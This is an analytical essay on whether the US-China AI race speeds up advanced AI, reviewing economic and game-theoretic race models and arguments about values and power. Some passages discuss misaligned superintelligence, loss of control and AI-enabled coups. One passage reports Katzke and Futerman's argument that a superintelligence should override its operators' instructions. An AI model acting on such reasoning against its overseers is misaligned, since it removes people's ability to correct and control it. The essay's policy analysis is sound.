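Anyone who compares American and Chinese models by asking them political questions has to distinguish between these stages. If a chatbot on a Chinese website won't discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, a filter on the website may be responsible, and the same model may answer freely on a user's own computer. If it refuses there too, the refusal probably comes from its training. The language of the question may also affect the answer, because a model learns about an event from different texts in Chinese and in English. What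 a model writes about democracy is also weak evidence of how it would act if it were helping to run an army.

Lehane claims that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek more readily explain how to commit identity fraud and steal intellectual property. He thinks this reflects the Communist Party's attitude to American property rights. But it could just as well be because DeepSeek put less work into safeguards, in which case the models' answers wouldn't be evidence of the party's values.

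### From values to haste

Even someone who is sure that American values are better than the Chinese government's has no reason yet to want advanced AI sooner. Mateusz, a writer for the research group Convergence Analysis, separates four claims that people tend to run together:

1. Some possible AI system would give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage.
2. It would be good, other things being equal, for America to be the first to have one.
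3. America can build such a system soon enough to justify the investment.
4. Racing to build it is America's best bet for ensuring that its values prevail, even after rivals react.

Only the second claim is about whose values are better. A person could accept it wholeheartedly and reject any of the others.

Values justify haste only if the first powerful system permanently shapes the future. Suppose, with invented dates, that an American company can finish a model in March and a Chinese company will finish an equally capable one in December. The American model's owners gain only nine months of influence unless the model can make American leadership permanent in that time. But the company could also spend those nine months checking the model's values before releasing it. It needs to hurry only if delaying the release would lose it the lead, or if only a long lead would be useful.

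Mateusz doubts that even a very large advantage would let America impose its values without unacceptable moral harm. He counts the wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq as abject failures, although America was far stronger than its opponents in all three. That is too harsh on the invasion of Iraq, which did remove Saddam Hussein. Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show how decisive a technological lead can be, and America did defeat Iraq's army in a hundred hours of ground fighting. But spreading democracy is more like what America attempted after the 2003 invasion, when it struggled for years to get the government it wanted in Iraq.

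Mateusz also mentions North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose inhabitants have Stone Age technology and have driven off every attempt at contact. The example is weak, as he partly concedes, because modern states have little to gain by subduing the islanders. The United States would try much harder to subdue China if it feared for its own survival.

One of Amodei's two answers is that each generation of AI can help to design the next, so the leader may pull further ahead. He wants to make sure that an authoritarian country isn't the first to reach that point. The case for haste depends on this assumption about AI research, which Aschenbrenner also makes.

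Amodei's other answer doesn't depend on anyone pulling ahead. Even if several powers had equally strong AI and none could conquer the others, each might use it to repress its own people, who would have no powerful AI of their own. The world could divide into autocratic blocs, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. This is a good reason to fear AI in the hands of dictators, but a rather poor reason to hurry, because if China's government can use AI to lock in its rule without winning the race, it can also do so after losing. To prevent that, America would have to get so far ahead that it could limit what the Chinese government does inside China. Amodei says a dominant coalition might restrain autocracies and limit their abuses, but that would take much more than building advanced AI first.

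The other two demands give even less reason to bring advanced AI forward. If the aim is for models to express liberal values, developers need time to choose the principles, train the raters and test the result, and a deadline makes each of these harder. If the aim is for other countries to buy American products, being early may help, because customers who have built their systems around one supplier's products tend to stay with that supplier. But the products have to be good and cheap enough to sell, and they don't have to be AGI. Lehane evidently doesn't expect being first to be enough, because he also wants governments to coordinate a worldwide ban on Huawei's chips.

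Democracies don't have to rush to keep control of advanced AI, because control depends on their lead over rivals. In 2024 Amodei wanted the coalition of democracies to scale quickly and block its adversaries' access to chips. In 2026 he called blocking China's access to chips and chipmaking tools perhaps the most important single thing to do. Someone who shares his values could support export controls and still want American companies to slow down.

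### A system with nobody's values

An American system built in a rush might not carry American values. If its developers fail to align it, their own support for democracy will matter little. Tegmark therefore thinks the entente strategy is flawed whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. In a passage that Mateusz quotes, he calls it a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either crosses the finish line.

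*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) points out that developers might specify the wrong goals, or specify the right goals and find that the system has learned something else. Values such as liberty and fairness seem especially hard to specify, because people who share them disagree about what they require in particular cases. Developers can now correct a chatbot's political answers after users complain, but they might not be able to correct mistakes in a system powerful enough to give its owner dominance over other countries.

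Supporters of racing can reply that Chinese developers face the same difficulty. They might say that if somebody is going to take the risk, it should be a company in a country with a free press and independent courts, because that company is more likely to notice that something is wrong. This is a fair point if the American company is more careful and has enough of a lead to act on what it notices. But it is an argument about safety rather than values, because a superintelligence that ignored its makers' intentions would be no more liberal if an American company had built it.

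The reply also assumes that Chinese developers would take the gamble just as soon without American pressure.

### Power at home

If the alignment problem turns out to be easy and the system does exactly what its owners want, the danger comes from the owners. Katzke and Futerman agree that a world dominated by America would be better than one dominated by China or Russia if America stayed liberal and democratic, but they doubt it would. A superintelligence that gave America a decisive advantage over other states would also give the few people who controlled it that kind of advantage over other Americans. These people might be the leaders of one company, the head of a government project or part of the security services. A coup would be far more likely to succeed, and democracy would depend on their goodwill.

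A fully obedient system would serve whoever gave it orders. Katzke and Futerman think that a superintelligence would instead have to follow moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions, just as we want soldiers to refuse illegal orders. The demand that democracies control the strongest systems can therefore conflict with the demand that those systems hold liberal values, because a system with firm liberal values would sometimes have to disobey an elected government.

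A race would leave little time to resolve this. Katzke and Futerman argue that a state racing to superintelligence would have to work quickly, in secret and without public input, so even winning would probably not preserve liberal democracy. Their objection applies most clearly to a government programme like the "Manhattan Project" that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended. Several competing private companies now build America's frontier models, which makes it harder for any one group to take control. But a race between states is also the most likely reason for a government to merge these companies' efforts or take them over.

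Amodei accepts much of this. He ranks democracies with strong AI second among the actors he fears most, after the Chinese Communist Party, and AI companies fourth. He compares democracies' AI to an immune system, which people need but can turn on them. He says democracies should use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

He considers mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home entirely illegitimate. Existing law may not be enough to prevent them. He thinks the American government could probably record all conversations in public places without violating the constitution, and could then use AI to work out the loyalties of many or most citizens. He would support new laws against this, or even a constitutional amendment. He is less categorical about autonomous weapons, which democracies may need to defend themselves.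 There he mainly fears that a handful of people could operate an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation.

These limits are sensible, but Amodei's forecast may leave little time to enact them. An amendment needs the approval of three-quarters of the states, and most bills in Congress never become law. He also notes that some existing safeguards are eroding in some democracies. If he is right about the timing, the faster America races, the more likely it is to have the weapons before it has the limits. Amodei would answer that a slower America might lose to a country with no limits. That answer is only as strong as the evidence that China would win, and accepting it would not get the limits enacted any sooner.

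### Disagreement within the West

People in the West don't agree on what Western values are. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the Action Plan's provisions on free speech and American values focus particularly on removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from federal frameworks. Millions of Americans would consider at least one of those removals contrary to American values. A model that satisfies Trump's order might have to change after the next American election.

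Europeans and Americans disagree as well. Lehane lists a free market first among the principles of democratic AI, and he complains that some American states are writing laws modelled on the European Union's AI rules. He says people's "freedom of intelligence" needs protection from both autocratic powers and "layers of laws and bureaucracy". But elected European governments approved the EU rules, and many Europeans would call them an expression of democratic values rather than a threat to them. Transformer reports that Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard", a category that includes European countries such as France.

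Supporters of racing can fairly reply that these disagreements are small compared with the difference between an elected government and the Chinese Communist Party. An American who hates Trump's order can say so in print, sue the government and vote for somebody who will repeal it. Aschenbrenner, whom Katzke and Futerman quote on this point, hopes for a country that keeps "letting radically different values flourish" and doesn't want superintelligence to enforce any one set of values.

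Protecting the right to disagree is probably the most attractive version of the demand, since it doesn't require Westerners to agree on anything else. It is quite different from asking for AI that carries Western values. A government that wanted to protect disagreement would be wary of telling developers which views their models should express. It would also have to make sure that whoever controlled the most powerful system could lose an election and would then hand it over.

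## How rivalry changes speed in models of technology races

Economists have built mathematical models of races to invent things since the 1970s, usually races between companies competing for a patent. In some of these models, rivals speed each other up, which supports the common assumption that racing brings an invention sooner. In others, a rival doesn't affect the date of the invention, or makes each competitor try less hard.

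### The simplest race

Suppose a developer succeeds in building AGI at a constant yearly rate h. The expected wait is then 1/h years, so if h is 0.1, the developer needs 10 years on average. If a second developer works independently at the same rate, the combined rate is 0.2, and the first success comes after 5 years on average. With n such developers, the expected wait for the first success is 1/(n × h) years.

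Before the two developers react to each other, the expected wait is 5 years, shorter than for one developer only because two are trying. If rivalry then makes each of them work harder, so that h, each developer's annual rate of success, rises from 0.1 to 0.15, the combined rate becomes 0.3 and the expected wait falls to 3.3 years. Only this further reduction of about 20 months is due to rivalry. It raises the chance of AGI within five years from 63 to 78 per cent.

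This assumes that the developers don't depend on the same resources, which is rarely true in AI. Suppose that a developer's success rate is proportional to its share of the world's advanced chips, and that factories can't make any more. If one developer with all the chips would have a rate of 0.1 a year, two developers with half the chips each would have rates of 0.05, and the expected wait would be 10 years in both cases. If the two developers tried harder, they would bid more for chips, but the expected date wouldn't change until the higher price led somebody to build another factory.

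Rivalry saves less time when developers depend on the same ideas. Suppose two developers must both wait an average of five years for a discovery that neither can speed up, and each then needs an average of five years for its own work, with a constant chance of finishing at any time. One developer alone would take 10 years on average. The first of two to finish would take 7.5 years on average if they didn't race, and 6.7 years if rivalry made each work 50% faster. Rivalry therefore saves 10 months, compared with 20 if the whole 10 years were each developer's own work. It could save nothing if it made the developers secretive. If competition raised each one's rate of progress by half, but losing the other's published research then cut that rate by a third, each would be back at its original rate.

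### Does each competitor work harder?

*Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models how much identical firms choose to invest when they compete for a prize that goes only to the first to succeed. Each firm sets its investment at the start. A larger investment raises the firm's success rate, though with eventually diminishing returns. A firm's chance of winning is its share of all the firms' combined success rate.

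Loury found that, once there are at least two firms, each invests less as their number grows, because its chance of winning falls while a given investment costs the same. The first success still comes earlier, because the new firms raise the combined chance of success at any given time by more than the other firms' cutbacks lower it. The earlier success depends on an assumption that seems reasonable, that when one firm invests slightly more, the others cut back only slightly.

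A year later, *Market Structure And Innovation* (Lee and Wilde, 1980) added a running cost to the fixed cost each firm pays at the start. The running cost ends when any firm succeeds. With this change, each firm works harder as the number of rivals grows, which reverses Loury's result on effort. A firm that wins today gives up its chance of winning later, but that chance is worth less when it has many rivals, so it has less reason to hold back.

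Some invented figures show how both models can lead to earlier discovery. Two developers with rates of 0.1 expect to take 5 years, and a third now joins them:

| How the developers react | Each one's rate | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|
| They don't | 0.10 | 3.3 years |
| Each works less, as in Loury | 0.09 | 3.7 years |
| Each works harder, as in Lee and Wilde | 0.11 | 3.0 years |

Even in Loury's case the wait is well under 5 years, but that is because there is a third developer. The developers' reactions to one another lengthen the wait by four months. AI developers have both kinds of cost, since they build data centres in advance and pay for staff and electricity as they go. A developer that loses the race can still use its data centres for other work, so they are a less risky investment than the ones Loury had in mind.

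Another of Loury's results matters more here because it holds the number of firms fixed. Each firm invests more than would be best for society, even if the prize is worth no more to the winner than to society. Part of what a firm gains by winning is what its rival loses, and the firm doesn't count that loss. A planner in charge of the same firms would have them spend less and wait longer. Lee and Wilde dispute two of Loury's other conclusions but not this one. Loury's result is probably the best theoretical support for the step from 5 years to 3.3, because it compares the same developers with and without rivalry, but it gives no reason to think the step is that large.

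### Moving before the other side does

A developer may also have to decide when to use a technology it already has. Waiting often has advantages. For example, computing gets cheaper over time, so a company that delays a huge training run may save a lot of money. But if it waits, a rival may go first. Preemption means acting earlier than one otherwise would because a rival might go first.

Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, analysed the problem for two firms that can watch each other and can't commit to waiting. In an example with invented figures, a firm with no rival would adopt the technology in 2035. With a rival, going first in 2035 is worth 10, and one less for each year earlier, while going second is worth 4. Each firm would rather go first in 2034, for 9, than go second, but then its rival would rather go first in 2033,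 for 8. This continues until 2029, when going first is so early and so expensive that it is worth only 4, the same as going second. A firm will therefore adopt in 2029, six years earlier than it would have without a rival.

In *Innovation in a generalized timing game*, Smirnov and Wait (2013) describe an outcome in which one firm enters much earlier than a monopolist would. The other firm adopts the technology later, when the cost has come down. So in this model, rivalry brings forward the first use of a technology, but not necessarily everyone's use of it.

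How rivalry changes speed depends largely on how valuable it is to be first. Fudenberg and Tirole found that if the gain from preemption is small enough, both firms can wait and adopt late, because neither wants to start the rush. Smirnov and Wait also describe cases in which it is better to be second, since a phone maker that launches later may have a better phone that costs less to make. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler (2014), in *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games*, show that results for two players need not hold for more. Smirnov and Wait cite earlier work by the same pair, which found that extra firms don't always shorten the delay.

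Uncertainty also gives rivals a reason to wait. Weeds found that two firms may both put off an investment if the technology is risky enough, because each prefers to learn more before it spends money it can't get back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) cites this finding, though its own model concerns countries that race despite a danger to both.

In models of preemption, rivalry leads competitors to adopt a technology earlier but doesn't speed up research. These models fit a company that releases a finished AI system before testing it properly, or a government that pays for a data centre now although it would be cheaper in three years. They fit less well if the obstacle to AGI is an idea that nobody has had, because no one can adopt an idea before someone has it.

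### When a follower gives up

In the simplest models of a technology race, no developer can be ahead. If success takes ten years on average, a developer that has worked for nine years without success still expects to need another ten, the same as one that has just started. Doraszelski (2003) points out that a firm's past research has no bearing on its present efforts in these models. That is hard to believe for AI, where developers build each model on what they learned from the last.

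If experience improves a firm's chances of winning, a firm that is behind may decide that the race is hopeless. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues model two firms that must each complete a number of steps. In each period, a firm can do nothing, take one step, or take two steps at more than twice the cost of one. It learns what its rival did only after the period ends. A firm with no rival would always take one step at a time, because hurrying costs more per step.

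If the firms are level and the prize is large enough, both take two steps each period. If one is a single step behind, it gambles, either dropping out or taking two steps to catch up, and the leader has to gamble on its pace too. If the follower is two or more steps behind, it drops out, and the leader slows to the cheaper pace of one step per period. A level race of 20 steps therefore takes 10 periods, while a leader with 20 steps to go and a rival two steps behind takes 20, the same as it would with no rival.

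The follower drops out because it can't overtake the leader within one period, and the leader can speed up once it sees what the follower has done. The follower would spend a lot of money and still lose. It needs some way of overtaking to stay in the race. If the work has several stages, it might get lucky and finish an early one first. It might also get ahead in secret, since a leader that learns of its rival's progress late can't respond in time. As the delay before each firm sees the other's work approaches zero, even the smallest lead becomes enough to make the follower quit.

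A firm that quits a race loses only the prize, while a country that quits might end up under its rival's dominance. In this model, that fear of defeat works like a bigger prize, because it increases the difference between winning and losing. Fudenberg and colleagues found that a bigger prize makes close rivals compete harder and for longer, but makes no difference once one is two or more steps ahead. A government that can't overtake would therefore still be wasting its money, however much it feared defeat. To keep the leader hurrying, a follower needs a realistic chance of making a breakthrough or stealing the leader's work.

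Some evidence from real companies suggests that competition can discourage followers. *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) found an inverted U, with innovation highest at moderate levels of competition and lower at both extremes. Firms that are level with each other innovate to get ahead. A firm that has fallen behind has less to gain from catching up if it would then face intense competition from the leader. More competition encourages innovation at first, but it also leaves more industries with one firm ahead and a follower with little incentive to innovate.

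Aghion and colleagues tested this in the 2002 version of *Competition and Innovation*, using patents that British firms obtained in the United States. The data also supported two further predictions from the paper, that the gap between leaders and followers grows with competition and that the inverted U is steeper in industries where firms are more evenly matched. But patent counts across many industries don't measure how soon anyone will reach a particular goal. The study is also about competition to sell products, so it is weak grounds for placing the United States and China on the curve.

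### Racing to the precipice

The best-known model of an AI race doesn't try to predict when AI will arrive. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, which the journal *AI and Society* published in 2016, ask how much safety competing teams would give up in order to win. The model has five variables:

- **n** is the number of teams.
- **c** is a team's capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and µ.
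- **µ** is the highest possible capability. When it is large, skill matters more than taking risks.
- **s** is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- **e** is enmity. At 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds. At 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Each team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team can therefore improve its chance of winning by taking fewer precautions, which lowers s, but this makes a disaster more likely if it wins.

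If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, they all choose the same level of safety, s. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by 1/µ times that amount, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But the cut also adds to the danger in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance when s = µ/(e × n), and the teams choose complete safety if that value is more than 1. If it is less than 1, every team gives up some safety without improving its chance of winning.

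Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when each team knows its own capability and when everybody knows everybody's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when µ is 1:

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0% | 80% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 56% | 83% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% | 83% |

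Less enmity between teams makes the race safer in every row of the table. More teams usually make it more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and with many teams the winner is unlikely to be weak.

Surprisingly, knowing rivals' capabilities can make a race more dangerous. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity. With a lead of 0.3, it chooses 0.3 if enmity is 1 and 0.6 if enmity is 0.5. A team that knows it is barely ahead drops nearly all its precautions. This is consistent with the idea that followers give up when they can see how far behind they are, because in both models a leader can relax if it knows it is far ahead but not if it knows its rival is close. Aschenbrenner makes the same assumption when he argues that a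 two-year lead would leave America time for alignment work.

Enmity is the model's closest equivalent to rivalry between states. American companies may well mind losing to a Chinese company more than losing to each other, but the model gives every pair of teams the same enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the model to firms that promise to give away part of any enormous profits. Losing then matters less to the firms, so they take more precautions, as they would if enmity were lower.

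This model is about safety, and its score determines which team finishes first but not when. If every team cuts its precautions equally, the same team still wins, and the formulas don't convert the cut into time saved. Bova and colleagues interpret capability as the speed at which a firm could develop AI without precautions, and they assume that precautions slow it down. Under that interpretation, a less careful race would also be faster, but we can't calculate how much faster because the model doesn't include how long precautions take. People who cite the model as evidence that rivalry shortens timelines are adding their own assumption.

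### Saving time by skipping safety

The model in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) does include time. A developer must complete W rounds of work to win a large prize. A safe developer pays for precautions and completes one round at a time. An unsafe developer doesn't pay and works s times as fast, where s is greater than 1 (here s stands for speed, not safety as above), so it needs only W/s rounds. With W = 100 and s = 1.5, it finishes in about 67 rounds. If it takes no precautions at all, it also risks a disaster in which it loses everything it has earned.

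One model simulates 100 developers who compete in pairs and tend to copy whoever earns more. Some always take precautions, some never do, and others start out safe and then do whatever their opponent did in the previous round. Developers also earn a little each round from selling what they have built so far, but an unsafe developer earns nothing in a round when it is caught.

When the race is short and the prize large, the outcome depends on the risk of disaster. Two safe developers share the prize after 100 rounds and two unsafe ones after 67, so the unsafe pair earns 1.5 times as much per round if there is no disaster. Both developers are better off being unsafe only if the risk is below 1 − 1/s, where s is the speed of unsafe development relative to safe development. Here s is 1.5, so the threshold is 33 per cent. But an unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe opponent, while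 two developers who make the same choice split it. In the simulation, unsafe development therefore spreads unless the risk is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78 per cent.

Han and colleagues use these thresholds to decide when regulation would help. They also show when rivalry changes the date:

- **Below 33 per cent**, the race takes 67 rounds, but the developers would have skipped precautions even if they had decided together. Rivalry saves no time.
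- **Between 33 and 78 per cent**, developers who decided together would take 100 rounds, and rivals take 67. Rivalry saves 33 rounds and leaves everyone worse off.
- **Above 78 per cent**, even rivals take precautions, so the race takes 100 rounds.

Rivalry can shorten this race by a third, but only in the middle range, where the winner also loses everything in between a third and three-quarters of races. The reduction is a third because s is set to 1.5. If precautions took up a tenth of a developer's time, skipping them all would shorten a 100-round race to 90 rounds.

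The length of the race also matters. At a risk of 60 per cent, nearly all developers behave unsafely when the race has 100 rounds. When it has a million, the prize is so distant that developers care more about their earnings in each round, and safe behaviour becomes the norm. If the risk is low, the authors think developers in a very long race may need encouragement to take more risks.

How often developers behave unsafely also depends on who competes with whom. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, ran the same race on networks in which each developer competes only with its neighbours. The results barely changed when every developer had the same number of neighbours, but unsafe behaviour became much rarer, at almost every level of risk and speed, when a few developers had far more neighbours than the rest. Competition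 in AI is also unequal, with a handful of companies that everyone else watches, so a model in which everyone competes with everyone may exaggerate how readily developers skip precautions.

### Which assumptions bring the date forward

The models give different results because their assumptions differ. Each result compares the same developers with and without rivalry.

| Assumption | Effect of rivalry on the date |
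|---|---|
| The first to succeed takes the prize, and extra effort raises the chance of success | Earlier |
| The technology is ready, waiting makes it cheaper, and being first is worth a lot | First use comes earlier |
| The same, but being first is worth little | Possibly none |
| Rivals are level, or the follower could still overtake | Earlier |
| The follower is far behind and both sides can see it | None |
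| Skipping precautions saves time, and the risk is moderate | Earlier |
| Developers would skip precautions anyway, or the risk is too high even for rivals | None |
| Progress depends on a fixed supply of chips or on a discovery nobody can hurry | Little or none |

These models don't estimate how many years sooner or later advanced AI would arrive because of rivalry between the United States and China. Their values were chosen to make the mathematics clear, and experiments are needed to test whether people behave as the models assume. But the models suggest that it matters whether Chinese developers could still overtake American ones, and whether American developers believe this is possible, because that belief keeps a leader from slowing down. It also matters whether money can relieve the shortages that hold developers back, and how much time precautions take.

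In these models, a rival country may also add less speed than one would expect. Suppose that two American companies are level and a Chinese company is well behind them. If we extend the race of Fudenberg and colleagues to three firms, the two leaders are already taking two steps at a time because of each other. The Chinese company can't make them go faster, and they wouldn't slow down without it. China could still bring advanced AI sooner by causing the American government to raise the prize or to pay for a pace that the companies couldn't afford on their own.

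## Whether states that fear a catastrophe must still race

Leaders who believe superintelligence could kill everyone have a reason not to race towards it. But many people who accept the danger expect America and China to race anyway, because a country that stops alone lets its rival win. If they are right, growing fear of a catastrophe won't delay advanced AI. Researchers have used game theory to work out when states would hold back, and they disagree sharply.

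### Two dilemmas

People who think the race is inevitable usually describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, after a 1950s thought experiment that RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) traces to RAND researchers. In it, two partners in crime are captured, and each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. But if both betray, both do worse than if they had kept silent.

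Two states can take the place of the prisoners, each deciding at the same time whether to race or hold back. The invented figures below show how much one state values each outcome. Its rival's figures are the same with the roles reversed.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 10 | 0 |
| **Race** | 12 | 1 |

If the rival holds back, the state gets 12 by racing and 10 by holding back. If the rival races, the state gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. So the state races, its rival does the same, and each ends up with 1 when both could have had 10 by holding back. Promises to hold back don't help, because each would gain by breaking them.

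In a trust dilemma, a state that races alone does worse than it would under joint restraint. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which only one of the figures above is different:

| Trust dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 10 | 0 |
| **Race** | 2 | 1 |

A state now races only if it expects its rival to race. Joint restraint and a race are both stable, since neither side could do better by changing course alone. With these figures, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too.

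### Why racing alone might be worth so little

Katzke and Futerman assume, as supporters of racing do, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If so, an American project might provoke China into attacking the project's data centres before completion.

There seem to be only three ways for America to race without a serious risk of war. China might not have noticed how important superintelligence is, but then America would have no Chinese project to race against. America might keep its project secret, but a project of that size would be very hard to hide. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that America would have no time to spare for safety. Good security would stop Chinese spies from keeping China in the race by stealing American research, but it would also give China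 more reason to attack.

These dangers make racing alone less attractive, but they don't prove it is worse than joint restraint. Katzke and Futerman chose the figures in their table to illustrate a trust dilemma and did not derive them. They say both countries would prefer that nobody built superintelligence if there were a "non-negligible" chance of war, loss of control or political upheaval at home. That doesn't follow, because a state may accept a small risk for a large enough prize.

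They also admit that fear alone may not stop a state. Suppose America is about to build superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it stops, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, leading to either a loss of control or Chinese dominance, which America considers equally bad. America will build, because a 10% risk is better than a 20% risk. But if inspections convinced America that the chance of China going ahead was only 5%, the same reasoning would lead it to stop.

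In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each choose between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one, which diverts resources from reducing risk. In their model, exactly one country will develop AGI, whatever they choose. If the advantage of being first is greater than the perceived downside of accelerating, both are likely to accelerate. If the downside is greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. The game therefore isn't always a prisoner's dilemma, despite the paper's title. A later RAND paper, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), also finds that risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

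Under the baseline strategy in this model, both countries keep developing AGI but don't sacrifice safety to beat each other, which is close to a world without state rivalry. But Abraham and colleagues assume that governments decide how fast AGI is developed. In America, companies mostly decide that, so they might keep speeding up to beat one another even if both governments chose the baseline.

### How bad the catastrophe has to be

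In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate how much a state must fear a catastrophe before it prefers to pause. Their paper has not yet gone through peer review, and two of its authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe.

In their model, a state that pauses makes its AI completely safe. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it does, there is a 15% chance that its AI causes a catastrophe. Winning safely is worth 1, and a catastrophe costs both states C, so a C of 5 means that it is five times as bad as a safe win is good. The results fall into four "strategic worlds":

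- **Safe Harmony:** each state pauses whatever the other does.
- **Trust:** each pauses if the other pauses and races if the other races.
- **Preemption:** both race. The prisoner's dilemma belongs here.
- **Subversion:** the leading state pauses and the one behind it races.

For two equally capable states, their formulas give the following thresholds:

| Assumptions | Joint pause is stable if C is above | A state pauses even if its rival races if C is above |
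|---|---|---|
| Loser gets nothing, and a state that races alone wins 82% of the time | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Loser gets nothing, and a state that races alone wins 68% of the time | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser gets 0.3, and a state that races alone wins 82% of the time | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Below the lower threshold the states are in Preemption, between the two thresholds they are in Trust, and above the higher one they are in Safe Harmony. Pausing becomes easier if racing is less likely to bring victory or if defeat is less harmful.

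Subversion can happen only if one state is ahead. Suppose America would beat China 88% of the time if both raced or both paused, the loser gets nothing, and C is 2. America then pauses whatever China does, and China races because this raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38% while America is paused. America pauses knowing that China is racing, despite the risk of losing its lead, which is what people who say that it can't pause usually fear. It can do this because a pause in this model only slows a state down and doesn't take it out of the race. If C were above about 3.6, China would pause too.

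The 15% risk comes from surveys of AI researchers, many of whom thought there was at least a 10% chance of a disaster. But they were estimating the danger of advanced AI, not the extra danger of building it in a hurry. The model treats all of that danger as the result of racing, so it probably overstates the benefit of pausing.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that leaders are becoming more afraid of losing control of AI, which would raise their estimate of C. They cite opinion polls, open letters from researchers and government action since 2023, including President Biden's executive order on AI. But Trump has since revoked that order, so it is weak evidence of what American leaders fear now.

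### Deploying at an expected loss

Tan reaches a much bleaker conclusion, which is that a worse catastrophe needn't make states any more careful. In the version of the model from May 2026, two states could each deploy AGI, and the first to do so takes the whole prize, V. Deploying costs I. The system is safe with probability π, and otherwise it causes a disaster that costs each state D. The expected payoffs are:

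- **First to deploy:** πV − (1 − π)D − I
- **The other state:** −(1 − π)D

The payoffs from going first and from not going first include the same expected loss from the disaster, so that loss cancels out when a state compares them. Going first is better whenever πV is greater than I, no matter how large the disaster's damage, D, is.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the system has an 85% chance of being safe, a state loses 10 by deploying it, each state loses 100 in a disaster, and the prize is worth 20. A state that deploys can expect to lose 8, but it can expect to lose 15 if its rival deploys instead, so it deploys. A state with no rival would wait until the prize was worth about 29, while a state that expects its rival to deploy would do so once the prize was worth about 12. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If each state lost 1,000 in a disaster rather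 than 100, the first threshold would rise to about 188 and the second would stay at about 12.

This affects timing as well as safety. If the prize doubled in value every year and the risk stayed the same, the rivalry in the first example would bring deployment forward by about 16 months. It would bring forward only the release, as in other models of preemption.

A state may hurry even more if it thinks its rival is careless, and in that case a greater fear of disaster makes it more eager to go first. Suppose it believes that its own system has an 85% chance of being safe but its rival's has only a 75% chance. If a disaster would mean a loss of 100, going first reduces the state's expected loss from 25 to 15. That gain of 10 covers the whole cost of deployment, so the state would rather deploy even if the prize were worth almost nothing.

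Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that does not strike first can expect to survive, so the worse a nuclear war would be, the less reason the state has to start one. In the AI race Tan describes, a state that waits is in just as much danger as one that deploys.

But this is true only because Tan assumes that if one state waits, the other deploys. If neither state deployed a system in the first example, neither would lose anything, which is better than losing 8. Tan explains that the model describes a race already under way, while Abraham and colleagues consider countries that can still choose whether to start one. In the two tables above, Tan looks only at the right-hand column, where the rival races. In both dilemmas, a state should race if its rival does, so Tan's result can't show which dilemma we are in.

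### What makes the catastrophe cancel out

The following game is a new, simplified version of all these models. Two states are equally capable. Winning is worth 1 and losing 0. If both hold back, each gets 0.5. If either state races, there is a 15% risk of a catastrophe that lowers each state's payoff by C. A state that races alone wins unless there is a catastrophe. If both race, each is equally likely to win.

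| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 0.5 | −0.15C |
| **Race** | 0.85 − 0.15C | 0.425 − 0.15C |

If the rival holds back, a state does better to hold back too when 0.5 is greater than 0.85 − 0.15C, meaning C is above about 2.3. The game is a prisoner's dilemma below that value and a trust dilemma above it. But if the rival races, the state faces the same expected loss of 0.15C whatever it does, and racing is better by 0.425. So Katzke and Futerman can be right that joint restraint is stable, while Tan is right that no catastrophe is bad enough to make a state hold back alone. If C is 10, two states that don't trust each other race and expect to lose about 1.1 each, although joint restraint would have given each 0.5.

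*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, uses almost the same game but measures gains and losses from the world as it is now. If a catastrophe would be 9 times as bad as winning would be good, joint restraint is stable once the risk is above 10%. If it would be 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. The essay also points out that a greater fear of losing doesn't make joint restraint less stable, because a state doesn't lose if it races alone or if both states hold back. But that fear does give a state more reason to race if it suspects its rival is racing.

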